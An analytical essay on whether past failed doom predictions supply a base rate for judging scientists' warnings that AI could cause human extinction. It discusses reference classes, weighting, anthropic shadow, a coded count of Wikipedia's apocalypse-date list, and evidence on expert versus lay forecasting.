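# Scientific warnings, prophecy and crank claims in base rates for the end of the world

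## Why failed doom predictions are used against warnings about AI

A doom prediction is a claim that humanity, civilisation or the world will end, with or without a date. People have made such predictions for thousands of years, and none has come true. In recent years several leading computer scientists, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, have warned that artificial intelligence could wipe out humanity. Critics often reply that all earlier predictions of doom were wrong, so nobody should expect these warnings to be more accurate. Defenders answer that a computer scientist's warning should not be grouped with a street preacher's. Much of the dispute is therefore about how to sort past predictions, an old problem in probability theory.

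Written out, the critics' argument has four steps:

1. Many people have predicted that the world, or humanity, was about to end.
2. All of them were wrong.
3. People who warn that AI could cause human extinction are making a prediction of the same kind.
4. So they are probably wrong too.

A reference class is the set of past cases someone reasons from, and the base rate is the share of those cases that came true. The base rate serves as a starting estimate for a new case. Critics who cite failed doom predictions against warnings about AI use past doom predictions as the reference class, take the base rate to be zero or close to it, and apply that rate to AI.

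This argument is inductive, like expecting a train to be late because the last ten were, so its conclusion can be false even if every premise is true. *Memetic Judo #1*, an essay for people who encounter the argument in public debate, grants it some force and treats it as a rule of thumb for those who have not looked into the matter. Step 1 needs no defence. Step 2 is safe for predictions that all or nearly all humans will die, because nobody would be around to record a success. It is much less safe for predictions of famine, plague or war, which popular lists of failed predictions also contain. Most of the disagreement is about step 3 and the words "of the same kind".

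### The messianic comparison

The political scientist Ryan Briggs defended that step in *The AI messiah* (2022), which he posted on the forum of the effective altruism movement. Members of the movement try to work out how to do the most good, and many of them worry about AI, so they were likely to resist his argument. Briggs imagined a man who walks up to you and says that God is coming to earth, maybe in one or two hundred years, maybe in twenty. The man says that if people have prepared, heaven on earth will follow and their descendants may spread across the galaxy, but if they haven't, everyone will die, or worse.

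Briggs claimed that most arguments for spending heavily on AI alignment (research on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) have the same form. He gives such arguments a weight very close to zero because humanity has heard many of them and all have been wrong so far. Surveys of experts would not move him much if the experts belong to the community making the claim, since believers in past prophecies could have surveyed their own elders with equally impressive results.

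Briggs sorts claims by the kind of story they tell, regardless of who tells it or how they came to believe it. When a reader asked him to define his reference class, he said it was all claims that a godlike creature is coming, possibly soon, with paradise for the prepared and death for everyone else. That is narrower than "all predictions of enormous change" and wider than predictions about any one technology. The SSRC, an American research council for the social sciences, published an essay that makes a similar comparison, setting Isaiah's image of the wolf living with the lamb beside present-day fears of superintelligent machines.

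The readers who answered Briggs mostly criticized his choice of reference class. One offered three other people who might walk up to you: a physicist in 1942 who says atomic weapons are coming and could end humanity, a doctor in January 2020 who says a new disease may kill millions, and an Aztec scout in 1519 who reports strangers in giant boats on the eastern coast. All three deserved a hearing. But the reader chose them because they turned out to matter, which is as selective as listing only predictions that failed. Another reader, sympathetic to the examples, noted that they match only the ruin in Briggs's story, and that fulfilled promises of heaven on earth are much harder to find.

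Another objection is that the many messianic claims Briggs mentions may be a smaller sample than they appear, because they are not all independent. One reader pointed out that most religions have no hidden saviour about to return and remake the world. Christianity and Judaism do, and a great many later prophets drew on them. If a thousand preachers base their predictions on the same book, their failures should count as closer to one failed prediction than to a thousand.

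The environmentalists' case also fits the same form: human greed and error have brought a disaster near, perhaps twenty years away and perhaps a century, and if we change our ways we will live in harmony. Hardly anyone takes this resemblance as a reason to reject climate science. I think this is the hardest objection for Briggs to answer, because a test that can't be used to distinguish climatologists from prophets leaves out something important.

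The most fundamental reply is that the importance of a track record depends on whether you can examine the evidence yourself. If you believe a claim because certain people believe it, their judgement stands in for evidence you have not seen, so you should check their record and the record of people who reason as they do. If you can examine the evidence, their record matters much less. For example, if a man who habitually exaggerates good news tells you the weather is lovely while you are standing in the sunshine, his habit gives you no reason to doubt that it is sunny.

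Ordinary readers may not be able to judge the evidence on AI in that way. One person who works on AI risk conceded in a reply to Briggs that most people are right to stay unmoved by a long and clever argument, because they have met other clever arguments that were wrong. He trusted his own community's habits of checking enough to take such arguments further. Briggs agreed that this accounted for much of their disagreement. They differed over how far to trust one's own reading of an argument, and the history of prophecy does not settle that question.

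Briggs later narrowed his claim. He still thinks messianic stories about AI are very likely wrong, and he called their match with older prophecy an exceptional coincidence at the least. But people raised in cultures shaped by Christianity or Judaism may use that story to describe a danger they only half understand, and the danger could still be real. He warned against treating his argument as a reason for complacency about AI. On this later view, the likeness to prophecy is more a reason to doubt the details of a story, such as a single godlike machine and a choice between heaven and ruin, than to doubt the danger itself.

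### Printing presses and coffee

Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for computing with Hinton and Bengio, rejects their fears about AI. TIME's *Yann LeCun*, a profile from his years as chief AI scientist at Meta, reports that he called existential fears about AI "preposterous" and akin to an "apocalyptic cult". He and another AI researcher, François Chollet, also worry about how such talk affects the people who hear it, according to The Decoder's *AI doomsayers are creating a cult of despair, two leading researchers warn*. Perhaps they are right about that, but warnings about AI could make people miserable and still be correct.

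LeCun also argues from the history of technology. In posts from late 2023, preserved in a collection on Hugging Face, he wrote that technologies which spread knowledge always provoke opposition from people who want control. He passed on a remark by the United Arab Emirates' minister for AI, who blamed the decline of the Ottoman Empire on a sultan's ban on the printing press in 1515. LeCun used the example of printing again in a 2026 talk at the United Nations, transcribed in *On the importance of Open Source AI* (Belshaw, 2026). He compared restricting access to AI on security grounds with restricting printing in the fifteenth century, and spoke of "medieval obscurantism". Fortune (2026) reported that he also cites past technological revolutions to dispute forecasts of mass unemployment.

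These precedents are about censorship and jobs. They bear on extinction only through a general suspicion that people panic over new inventions that turn out fine. The website Pessimists Archive supports this suspicion with old newspaper clippings about the dangers of bicycles, lifts and radio. The investor Marc Andreessen cited it in an essay on AI, and the AI researcher Andrew Ng has wondered whether today's statements about extinction will end up there too.

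The simplest version of the argument comes from an online thread, which claimed roughly that people once worried about coffee, we now know coffee is safe, and therefore AI will be safe. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander, who takes the danger from AI seriously, had seen so many arguments of this type that he tried to work out what such an argument could prove.

Perhaps the speaker means that most technologies do no great harm. But the same people cite overpopulation and global cooling, which are not technologies. Perhaps the speaker means that the world never ends. But those who feared overpopulation or cooling mostly predicted that many people would die, not everyone, and Alexander counts the Black Death, the Second World War and AIDS as mass deaths that did come. (He names disasters here, where the argument needs predictions of disasters. A plague that nobody foretold is no credit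 to forecasters.)

Alexander next tried reading the coffee example as an existence proof that people who warn of disaster can be wrong. That refutes anyone who is absolutely certain AI will be a catastrophe, but almost nobody is. He admitted that his own side uses the same kind of argument. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who warns about AI, likes to tell how the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting energy from atoms less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. The story shows that experts can be wrong about what is impossible, but it doesn't show that superintelligent AI is possible, just as the coffee example doesn't show that AI is harmless.

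A more promising reading is that the coffee example reminds listeners of other panics, such as those over marijuana and violent video games, and leads them to conclude that worries usually come to nothing. But listeners can just as easily recall tobacco, leaded petrol and OxyContin, where people worried too little and too late. To support the conclusion, somebody would have to show that groundless panics outnumber neglected dangers. Alexander described this as somewhere between "nobody has done it" and impossible in principle, and added that requiring it would rule out most public argument.

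In his last attempt to make sense of the argument, Alexander treated the fear of coffee as a single data point. How much it should shift our estimate depends on how it was chosen. It should shift the estimate slightly if someone drew it at random from a fair list of everything people have ever feared, but almost not at all if someone went looking for a fear that came to nothing, since everyone already knew that at least one such fear existed. Alexander ended by saying he still did not know what people who use the argument are thinking. He also noted that the fear of coffee was not so foolish, because kings thought coffee houses bred revolution, and coffee houses did play a part in the Glorious and French Revolutions.

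I think the interpretation about memory deserves more consideration than he gave it, because a critic can use it to decide what to count. The requirement for a fair list applies equally to anyone who answers the example of coffee with the example of tobacco.

### Whether scientists belong on the list

The usual reply accepts that past doom predictions failed but denies that this record applies to AI. Most failed doom predictions were religious. A scientific warning, on this view, is a different sort of claim because people trained in a relevant field make it, using evidence that others can check. Will Petillo, in a passage he contributed to *Memetic Judo #1*, tried to recall every doom prediction that a large share of the relevant experts had supported, and came up with four. He classed the Malthusian crisis, in which population outruns food, as false, though hardly a doom prediction. He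 classed the ozone hole, climate change and nuclear war as real dangers that people had averted, at least for now or in part.

That is three out of four, compared with roughly zero for the unsorted list. Petillo worked from memory and called his own verdicts subjective, so the fraction is weak evidence. The verdict "real but averted" also depends on what would have happened without preventive action, and a defender of almost any failed prediction can claim it. Still, the exercise shows how much the base rate can change when someone changes which predictions are counted.

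*Don't Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses*, a response to Briggs first published on the blog Cold Button Issues, says only "maybe" to the idea that scientists predict doom better than pastors. Its author prefers an objection based on survivorship. Anyone who compiles a list of past doom predictions must live in a world that did not end, so the list would show only failures no matter how dangerous the past had been.

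The effect is easy to put in numbers. Let P be the probability that a catastrophe strikes in some period, and Q the probability that humanity survives if it does. Among the worlds that still have people in them afterwards, the share with that catastrophe in their past is

PQ / (1 − P + PQ).

Suppose a catastrophe has a 20 per cent chance of happening, and people have a 10 per cent chance of surviving it if it does. Of the cases in which people are still alive afterwards, about 2.4 per cent include the catastrophe. If nobody can survive it, that share is zero, however likely the catastrophe was. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom named this effect the anthropic shadow, and argued that it probably leads us to underestimate the risk from asteroids, supervolcanoes and similar hazards.

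One commenter on the post accepted the formula but rejected the inference drawn from it. The commenter imagined a coin of unknown bias and a blue tile. Someone flips the coin hundreds of times and, if it ever lands heads, probably paints the tile red. People who end up with blue tiles will on average have seen fewer heads than the bias would suggest. They should still estimate the bias by counting heads, because the bias affects the tile's colour only through the flips, whose results they already know. In the analogy, heads are catastrophes and a blue tile means we are alive, so our survival should add nothing to what we learn from the catastrophes in our past. The post's author replied that anyone can look at a red tile, whereas nobody can observe their own extinction. The commenter accepted this difference but did not see why it changed the calculation, and the exchange ended without agreement.

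Survivorship is therefore a contested reason to discount the record, and even if it holds, it covers only some predictions. A famine that killed a billion people would have left billions more to record that the forecast had come true. Survivorship also doesn't help distinguish good forecasters from bad ones, because it applies equally to the failed predictions of psychics and astronomers.

### The reference-class problem

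Briggs and Petillo disagree about the base rate because they count different things, and AI warnings belong in both of their classes. Philosophers call this the reference-class problem. Any single case belongs to many classes, and the classes give different frequencies.

Life insurance is an everyday example. Suppose an insurer wants to estimate the chance that a 60-year-old woman who smokes and runs every week will die within a year. In this invented example, 1 in 200 women her age die within a year, compared with 1 in 80 of those who smoke and 1 in 400 of those who run every week. Neither of these smaller groups contains the other, so it's unclear which rate applies to her. The insurer could look only at 60-year-old women who do both, but if it has records for just thirty of them and none has died, the estimated risk would be zero, which no insurer would use to price a policy.

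Hans Reichenbach, a twentieth-century philosopher of probability, advised using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. For a sixty-year-old smoker, that means using figures for smokers of sixty rather than for everyone of sixty. This is sensible, and most professional forecasters do something like it, but it doesn't settle when statistics stop being reliable. It also doesn't help when two classes overlap but neither contains the other, as with smokers and runners, or "stories about a godlike being" and "warnings from trained scientists". And the class that fits AI most closely, extinction warnings from many experts in the field building the technology, is so small that a single disputed case would change the result substantially.

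Wesley Salmon, another philosopher of science, set a stricter condition: a proper reference class must have the same frequency in every part, however it is divided. Few real classes meet this condition, but it provides a practical test of whether a distinction is worth drawing. Separating scientists' predictions of disaster from prophets' is useful only if the scientists' predictions have come true more often. In that case, a base rate that combines the two groups is too low for scientists and too high for prophets.

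In *The reference class problem is your problem too*, Alan Hájek (2007) argued that treating probabilities as degrees of belief instead of frequencies does not escape the reference class problem. He examined the main accounts of probability, which define it in terms of frequencies, equally likely cases, logical support, physical tendencies or rational degrees of belief. He argued that versions of each face the problem in some form, and that the versions that avoid it constrain probabilities so little that it is unclear why anyone should be guided by them.

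Hájek offered a partial solution, which is to treat every probability as conditional. The woman then has one chance of dying given that she smokes and a different chance given that she runs, so there is no puzzle about *the* chance that she dies. But an insurer must still set one premium, and Hájek conceded that the question of which condition to act on remains. Similarly, a critic who says "doom predictions always fail" has chosen a reference class, as has a defender who says "but these are scientists", and both should justify their choice.

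### Sorting, filtering and weighting

The reasons people give mostly come down to three criteria. Credentials are the forecaster's training, post, publications or reputation in a field, not their record of accurate forecasts. The method of reasoning is how the forecaster reached the claim, such as through revelation, numbers in scripture, omens, extending a curve, a causal model or expert judgement. Institutional backing is outside support, such as from a journal, an official assessment, a scientific consensus or a government. The three often occur together, but a professor can reason from omens, and a careful amateur can build a sound model that no institution endorses. Briggs's own test is the shape of the story, which can be the same whatever the forecaster's credentials, method or backing.

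Once someone has picked a criterion, there are two ways to apply it. Filtering removes from the reference class every case that fails the criterion and computes the base rate from what is left. Weighting keeps every case but lets some count for less than others. In symbols, give each past prediction a weight w, and a score t of 1 if it came true and 0 if it did not. The base rate is then

r = (sum of w × t) / (sum of w).

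Filtering is what happens when every weight is either 0 or 1.

In an invented list of twenty predictions, fifteen come from prophets, who were all wrong, and five from scientists, two of whom were right. If every prediction counts equally, the base rate of correct predictions is 2 in 20, or 10 per cent. Excluding the prophets raises it to 2 in 5, or 40 per cent. Counting each prophet's prediction as a fifth of a scientist's gives 2 divided by 8, or 25 per cent. The same record therefore produces different base rates depending on how much weight the prophets get.

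The lists that critics usually cite contain only failed predictions, so in the formula t is zero for every entry, and the base rate r is zero whatever the weights. Removing the psychics and bishops makes such a list shorter and more respectable, but the base rate stays at zero until somebody adds warnings that came true.

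## Sorting a popular list of failed predictions entry by entry

Anyone who looks up failed predictions of doom will soon find Wikipedia's list of dates predicted for apocalyptic events. It starts with a Jewish revolt against Rome in the year 66, and a copy from autumn 2026 has 199 rows. The editors class 181 as past predictions. Six give dates still to come, all from religious or mystical sources. The last 12 are scientific estimates, ranging from 300,000 years from now to the heat death of the universe.

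Most of the scientific predictions on the page are in those last twelve rows, and nobody can score them yet, though astronomers have already cast doubt on at least three. For instance, they have failed to find the dark companion star that was supposed to send comets toward Earth about every 27 million years. The argument about base rates concerns the other 181 rows, which all look like failed predictions until someone reads them one at a time.

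### Rules for coding a row

Some rows contain no prediction. Europeans took the Black Death as a sign of the end, and New Englanders did the same when smoke and fog darkened the sky in May 1780, but neither group had forecast anything. In Leeds in 1806, a woman wrote "Christ is coming" on eggs and put them back inside the hen. Other rows contain claims that could never fail. Emanuel Swedenborg held that the Last Judgement took place in the spiritual world in 1757, and Charles Taze Russell decided that Jesus had indeed come back in 1874, but invisibly. The simplest rule for coding all of these rows is to record whether somebody made a claim in advance that an ordinary observer could have seen fail.

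The next decision is whether to count dates or claimants. The preacher Herbert W. Armstrong has four rows, for 1936, 1943, 1972 and 1975. The radio host Harold Camping has four rows containing six separate dates. Edgar Whisenant, an engineer who set the rapture for 1988 and then moved it three times, also has four rows. Each date is a fair unit for measuring how often dates prove wrong. But Armstrong should count once in a measure of how often people who make such claims prove wrong, because his later dates were revisions of one belief. Merging the rows of each named claimant reduces the count from 181 to about 147. Also merging movements with their founders, such as the Millerites with William Miller, reduces it to about 143.

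The list needs a separate column for severity. More than fifteen rows predict the start of the Millennium, in most cases the thousand-year reign of Christ on earth, which is hardly a forecast of human extinction. The flying-saucer prophet George Van Tassel expected a Soviet attack on the south-eastern United States. A workable scale has four levels: all or nearly all humans die, civilisation collapses or a large share of humanity dies, one region suffers, or the world changes without mass death. Only predictions at the first level are extinction-level claims, the kind that critics compare with the strongest warnings about AI.

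Stated certainty varies just as much. Camping gave his 2011 date "beyond the shadow of a doubt". Chuck Smith, who founded a network of evangelical churches, expected the end by 1981 but added that he could be wrong. A list that records both men as simply wrong omits this difference. A forecaster who only calls something possible may have made no mistake if it does not happen.

Credentials should be those the person had when making the claim, because later fame can make an early prediction seem better qualified than it was. John Napier published his calculations of the end of the world from the Book of Revelation in 1593, but he didn't publish his logarithms until 1614, so nobody in 1593 could have trusted him because of them. Michael Stifel was a Lutheran pastor when he announced that Judgement Day would begin at eight in the morning on 19 October 1533, and his main work on algebra appeared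 eleven years later.

Institutional backing should count only when it comes from a body that can assess the evidence, such as a scientific journal or a government. Otherwise the Russian Orthodox Church would qualify. Institutions have acted on very few scientific warnings as practically as the Church did in 1408, when it decided not to compute the date of Easter beyond 1491 because it believed Christ would return in 1492.

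### What the count shows

We made the count in this table for this report. Under the main credentials test, a person qualifies if they were known chiefly as a mathematician, astronomer, physicist or physician, or held a university chair or an observatory post in one of those fields.

| Test | Rows | Claimants | Who passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any past date | 181 | 147 | Everyone |
| Wide credentials test: some training or work in science, medicine or engineering | 26 | 21 | The sixteen rows below, plus Jean de Roquetaillade, Michael Servetus, Nicholas of Cusa, Johann Jacob Zimmermann, Swedenborg, Whisenant (four rows) and the year-2000 computer bug |
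| Main credentials test | 16 | 14 | Arnaldus de Villa Nova, Johannes Stöffler (two rows), Stifel, Regiomontanus, Helisaeus Roeslin, Napier (two rows), Jacob Bernoulli, William Whiston, Annie Keeler, Camille Flammarion, Charles Piazzi Smyth, Gribbin and Plagemann, Isaac Newton, von Foerster and colleagues |
| Main test, judged when the claim was made | 12 | 11 | The same, without Stifel, Napier and Bernoulli |
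| Natural or technical cause, put forward by trained people | 6 | 6 | Bernoulli 1719, Whiston 1736, Flammarion 1910, Gribbin and Plagemann 1982, the computer bug, von Foerster 2026 |
| The same, after checking who said what | 3 | 3 | Gribbin and Plagemann, the computer bug, von Foerster |
| Support from a scientific journal or governments | 2 | 2 | Von Foerster, the computer bug |

Scientists account for about 9 per cent of the rows, or 14 per cent on the wide test. The wide test has no clear limit. Camping had a degree in civil engineering, and the Puritan minister Cotton Mather was a fellow of the Royal Society. Someone who wanted to make scientists look worse could add the two men's seven rows, for a total of more than thirty rows.

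A coder can't decide who belongs from the editors' labels alone. They call Whiston a theologian, though he had succeeded Newton in the chair of mathematics at Cambridge. They call Piazzi Smyth a "pyramidologist", which is fair, since he took his date from the measurements of the Great Pyramid, but he was also Astronomer Royal for Scotland. A coder who worked only from the page would miss both men, as well as Arnaldus, one of the leading physicians of his age.

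Eleven of the sixteen rows that pass the main credentials test, including Piazzi Smyth's, rest on scripture, prophecy, pyramids or signs in the sky. Stöffler, a professor of mathematics, read a gathering of planets in Pisces as an omen. Roeslin, a physician, based his prediction on a new star that appeared in 1572. Keeler, a doctor in Connecticut, thought an alignment of the planets in 1901 would complete the cycle begun in Noah's time. Although these people had scientific credentials, their predictions were not scientific warnings, which have to rest on evidence that others can check.

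Nor is it enough for the claim to involve a physical cause. Leland Jensen, the leader of a small religious sect, predicted that the Earth would capture Halley's Comet on 29 April 1986. Nancy Lieder expected a passing planet to tip the Earth over in 2003, and said aliens had told her so through an implant in her brain. The test in the table therefore requires a natural or technical cause and trained people behind it, and six rows pass. (Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues only just belong. Their paper in *Science* extended the curve of past population growth until it reached infinity on 13 November 2026, and since the real population left the curve in the 1990s, nobody had to wait for the day to see that they were wrong.)

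Two other rows cover public fears about Comet Elenin in 2011 and the end of a Maya calendar cycle in 2012. In both cases, scientists told people that nothing would happen.

### Whether the scientists said it

The count falls from six to three in the table's "after checking" row because three of the famous people do not seem to have predicted what the list attributes to them.

The list says Jacob Bernoulli predicted that a comet would destroy the Earth on 5 April 1719. Before he held any post in mathematics, Bernoulli published a theory of comets and used it to predict that the great comet of 1680 would return in 1719. Voltaire, who gives the date as 17 May in his letters on England, jokes that no astronomer in Europe went to bed that night, and says the comet never came. He mentions no danger to the Earth. Bernoulli was wrong about the comet's return, and somebody later turned his prediction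 into one about the end of the world.

The list's entry for William Whiston, dated 16 October 1736, most likely exists because later writers mistook a joke for a report. Whiston did think that a comet had caused Noah's flood and that another might one day burn the world, which made him an easy target. In 1732 a comic pamphlet appeared in a collection by Jonathan Swift, Alexander Pope and their friends. In it, Whiston interrupts a lecture on Tuesday 13 October to announce that a comet will end the world that Friday, and Londoners panic, confess, marry and start a run on the bank. That Friday would be 16 October, the day and month in the list. The list's year doesn't match the pamphlet, because 13 October fell on a Wednesday in 1736.

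The same problem affects the entries for scientists who failed the test of method. The astronomer Regiomontanus died in 1476, and the prophecy for 1588 comes from a verse that circulated under his name long afterwards. The verse predicts that empires will at least crumble if the whole world does not perish that year. The list also attributes to Newton a prediction that Christ's reign would begin in 2000. But elsewhere on the same page, the editors explain that Newton wrote down 2060 as a date before which the world would not end, to quiet people who kept predicting it, which makes him an unlikely source for the 2000 prediction.

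The prediction by the astrophysicist John Gribbin and Stephen Plagemann is genuine. It appeared in their 1974 best-seller, *The Jupiter Effect*. They knew that the planets pull on the Earth's crust far too weakly to matter, so they proposed an indirect cause. In March 1982 the planets would gather on one side of the Sun and make it more active. The stronger flow of particles from the Sun would disturb the Earth's weather, which would slightly change the speed at which the Earth turns. That jolt would set off faults that were ready to slip, above all the San Andreas in California.

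Each step involves something a physicist could measure, but the argument fails at the first one because the planets have only a small effect on the Sun as well. A tighter alignment in 1128 had passed without incident. In February 1982, a month before the date, Gribbin told the *New York Times* that the rise in solar activity had not come, and disowned the theory. But in April the two men published a second book, which argued that the effect had struck two years early and set off the eruption of Mount St Helens. Gribbin later wrote that he was sorry he ever had anything to do with it. Because his argument was scientific, he had a way to notice that he was wrong before the day arrived, but he still moved the date afterwards, as Armstrong and Camping had done.

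*The Jupiter Effect* belongs on a list of failed scientific warnings, but the disaster it predicted for California was regional, two levels below extinction on the severity scale.

### Flammarion and the comet's tail

Camille Flammarion's entry matters most here because it is the one critics would most like to have. It combines a well-known astronomer, a physical cause, a date and the death of everyone on Earth. According to the list, he predicted that Halley's Comet would poison the atmosphere in 1910 "and possibly snuff out all life on the planet".

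Flammarion first wrote about the danger for the Paris edition of the *New York Herald* in November 1909. Distillations' *The Comet Panic of 1910, Revisited* reports that he began by explaining that the comet's tail was far thinner than a cloud, so the Earth would almost certainly pass through it without any effect. He then speculated that hydrogen in the tail might combine with the oxygen we breathe and suffocate everyone, or that the air might lose nitrogen, leaving too much oxygen, and the human race would die in a fit of joy. He gave no mechanism for either. He ended by comparing the Earth to a locomotive running through fog. He also wrote in the article that "the poisoning of humanity by deleterious gases is improbable".

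Other newspapers repeated the part about deaths but left out the part about the locomotive. A New Zealand report from January 1910, preserved in Papers Past's *Halley's Comet*, keeps the "if" in Flammarion's remark about suffocation but little of his reassurance, and the local astronomer the reporter consulted thought the idea had some merit. By 1 February Flammarion was annoyed enough to write to the *Herald* that "the end of the world will not occur on May 19 next".

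A week later, on 7 February, astronomers at the Yerkes Observatory in Wisconsin announced that they had found cyanogen, a poisonous gas related to cyanide, in the comet's tail. A *New York Times* reporter asked Flammarion about it, and the famous words come from that report. Futility Closet's *A Tall Tail* (2014) gives the full sentence, which begins "Prof. Flammarion is of the opinion that". The reporter was paraphrasing him, but the list prints the paraphrase in quotation marks as if Flammarion had written it. Distillations accepts that he raised the possibility "without saying it was likely", and notes that other astronomers in the same story dismissed it.

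Readex's *All Human Life on Our Planet Will Then Be Snuffed Out* (2024), a collection of extracts from American newspapers of the time, contains one piece of contrary evidence. In a passage printed in Idaho on 12 April 1910, Flammarion declares in the first person that cyanogen will fill the atmosphere and kill all human life if the Earth passes through the tail. Readex takes this as proof that he stood by an alarming position.

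The passage would be damning if Flammarion wrote it, but there are two reasons to doubt that he did. It uses the same verbs as the *New York Times* paraphrase, "impregnate" and "snuff", which suggests that someone turned the reporter's sentence into a speech. It also treats the crossing as uncertain, although another of the same extracts reports that in early February Flammarion had given its hour, two in the morning on 19 May, and said the tail would probably be too thin to do harm. Nobody seems to have produced a manuscript or an interview that would settle whether he wrote it. On balance, he carelessly raised the possibility of a lethal outcome more than once but did not predict it.

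This entry ranks at the top of the severity scale, but its stated certainty is "improbable", and the event did not happen. If the entry stays in a base rate, it should count as a remote possibility someone mentioned rather than a confident forecast.

His colleagues were clearer. *Halley's Comet* (1910), published that March in the Bush Advocate, a New Zealand newspaper, collected their answers to the Paris press. Guillaume Bigourdan of the Paris Observatory expected no more disturbance than in 1819 and 1861, when astronomers believed the Earth had brushed against other comets. The observatory's director, Benjamin Baillaud, said that if the comet's atmosphere did collide with the Earth's, the comet might suffer more. Henri Deslandres, of the observatory at Meudon, expected some shooting stars. The alarm in the article came from chemists. One warned that cyanogen mixed with air is poisonous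 and hard to smell, and another added that the mixture can explode. Both were right that cyanogen is dangerous, although it smells of almonds. But the risk depended on how much of it would reach the ground, which was for astronomers to judge.

Deslandres appears elsewhere as an alarmist. Futility Closet reports that the *Washington Post* quoted him as saying the comet might cause torrential rain. A compiler could list him as a failed prophet or as one of the sober experts who were right, depending on which newspaper clipping they found.

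Historians are much more likely to have investigated a false story about Newton than one about a forgotten preacher, so checking only the famous names would remove false entries about scientists and leave those about everyone else. The prophets' entries also need checking, and some are wrong or disputed. Mother Shipton's verse about 1881 was a Victorian forgery. Historians dispute whether Pope Sylvester II or anyone else caused a panic in the year 1000. Scholars of the Maya found no ancient text that forecast disaster for 2012. A full check would probably remove many entries from every part of the list.

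### A list with more scientists on it

In 2019 the Competitive Enterprise Institute, an American think tank that campaigns against environmental regulation, published a list of failed environmental predictions, most of them taken from newspaper cuttings of the previous fifty years. Sorting it by the same rules gives a very different result. Hardly anyone on the list reasons from scripture. Many of the people quoted are scientists, and many of the others are politicians or campaigners.

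But the entries are mostly forecasts of famine, a new ice age, drowned coasts, droughts, or an Arctic without summer ice by a date that has passed, and few are predictions that everyone will die. One exception is a remark by the biologist Paul Ehrlich, who told the *New York Times* in 1969 that unless we were extremely lucky, everybody would disappear in a cloud of blue steam within twenty years. Other entries are deadlines for action, such as Gordon Brown's warning in 2009 that the world had fifty days to agree on climate policy. Such a deadline can pass without showing whether the warning was right. The list also includes ozone depletion, which Petillo classed as a real danger that was averted.

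The think tank's list is therefore the better source for a critic who wants to show that scientists get things wrong, while the encyclopedia's is better for one who wants a long record of extinction-level claims. Combining the two carelessly could give the false impression that scientists have a long record of predicting extinction. Both lists also leave out predictions that came true, and the think tank's title, *Wrong Again*, makes this explicit. Because most of the think tank's material comes from newspapers, a coder would have to check what the scientist behind each headline actually said, as with Flammarion.

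### Special pleading

A critic might object that every prophet on the list had a reason why the previous prophets did not count. After Christ failed to return in March 1844, the Millerites found a mistake in their arithmetic and announced 22 October. Whisenant, a former NASA engineer, had 88 reasons and some 23,000 clues, and when his date passed he too found an error. The critic would say that people who worry about AI are doing the same thing when they call those predictions religious and their own scientific, and would ask why anybody should accept the exception this time.

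Special pleading means exempting your own case from a rule without a reason you would accept from others. The critic is right that the temptation is strong. I think anyone who knows how every past prediction turned out and favours a conclusion about AI can find some criterion that separates AI from the failures. Petillo's four cases, recalled from memory, show how easily this could happen even to someone who is open about his method.

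Drawing a distinction is not in itself special pleading. Life insurers can fairly separate smokers from non-smokers because smokers die younger and every applicant is asked the same question. Whisenant's 23,000 clues also distinguished his prediction from others, but having more clues from the Bible had never made anyone more accurate.

The first part of the remedy is to set the rules before computing anything. Someone building a base rate would write down what counts as a claim, how to score severity, which positions and publications qualify a person, and what to do when sources conflict, then publish these rules and stick to them. The same rules have to apply to AI warnings. If government support or a paper in a good journal counts in favor of an AI warning, then government support must also count for the warning about the computer bug, and von Foerster's paper must count for his.

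The second part is to hide the outcomes from the people who apply the rules. An organiser would put each claim on a card in the claimant's own words from before the date, and remove the name, the year and anything about the outcome. The card would keep the claimant's training, argument and list of supporters. Two coders would score every card separately, and other people who had not seen the scores would decide whether each claim came true.

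If the two coders agree, the rules mean roughly the same thing to both of them. But raw agreement is misleading when a category is rare. Suppose, as an invented example, that both coders mark 14 of the 181 rows as scientific and 155 as not, and that each marks 6 further rows which the other does not. They agree on 169 rows out of 181, or 93 per cent. That sounds excellent, yet two people who each stamped 20 cards "scientific" at random would agree on about 80 per cent, simply because most cards are obviously something else. Researchers correct for this with a figure called Cohen's kappa,

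κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the agreement they observe and p_e is the agreement they would expect by chance. Here κ is (0.934 − 0.803) / (1 − 0.803), or about 0.66, on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. That is respectable, but the twelve rows in dispute are nearly as many as the fourteen on which the coders agree, so the organiser should publish the result both with them and without them.

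Blinding works badly if the coders see only the encyclopedia's list. Every coder knows that the world is still here, and so knows that any card predicting its end in a past century was wrong. The pack would also need warnings of epidemics, famines, wars and industrial poisons, some of which came true. Even then, coders would recognize a few cards, such as any that mention Halley's Comet.

The count in the table falls well short of this standard. One coder made it, knowing every outcome, and chose the rules after a first look at the rows. Readers who distrust the result can at least see who is in each group and move them to another.

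Even rules fixed in advance can be slanted, because the person who writes them already knows the famous cases. It would be fairer for a critic and a defender of AI warnings to each write a set of rules using the encyclopedia's list, then apply both sets, unchanged, to a collection of warnings neither had chosen.

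## Deciding how far a forecaster's credentials should count

A critic and a defender of AI warnings would probably both write base-rate rules that give a trained scientist more weight than a preacher. By Salmon's condition, that is justified only if scientists have been right more often. The encyclopedia's list can't show whether they have, because it contains failures from everyone. Better evidence comes from smaller questions that people with and without credentials have both answered, such as how many people an epidemic will kill or whether a government will fall.

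### Experts and the public

Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter (2021), in *How well did experts and laypeople forecast*, compared forecasts by 140 experts and 2,086 laypeople in the United Kingdom. In April 2020, a few weeks into the first Covid lockdown, they asked both groups to predict four outcomes of the pandemic by the end of the year. The experts were mainly statisticians, mathematical modellers, clinicians and epidemiologists, the sort of people journalists were consulting at the time. The table gives the median answers.

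| Forecast for the end of 2020 | Outcome | Experts | Most numerate quarter of laypeople | All laypeople |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths in the UK | 75,346 | 30,000 | 25,000 | 20,000 |
| Infections in the UK | about 6.4 million | 4 million | 800,000 | 250,000 |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, worldwide | 4.55 | 10 | 30 | 50 |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, UK | 11.8 | 9.5 | 30 | 40 |

The experts' estimates were closer than the laypeople's on every question. The experts also judged their own uncertainty better, though they were still overconfident. For each question, people gave a range that they thought had a 75 per cent chance of containing the answer, so about three of each person's four ranges should have contained it. On average, 1.8 of the experts' ranges did, compared with about 0.5 of the laypeople's.

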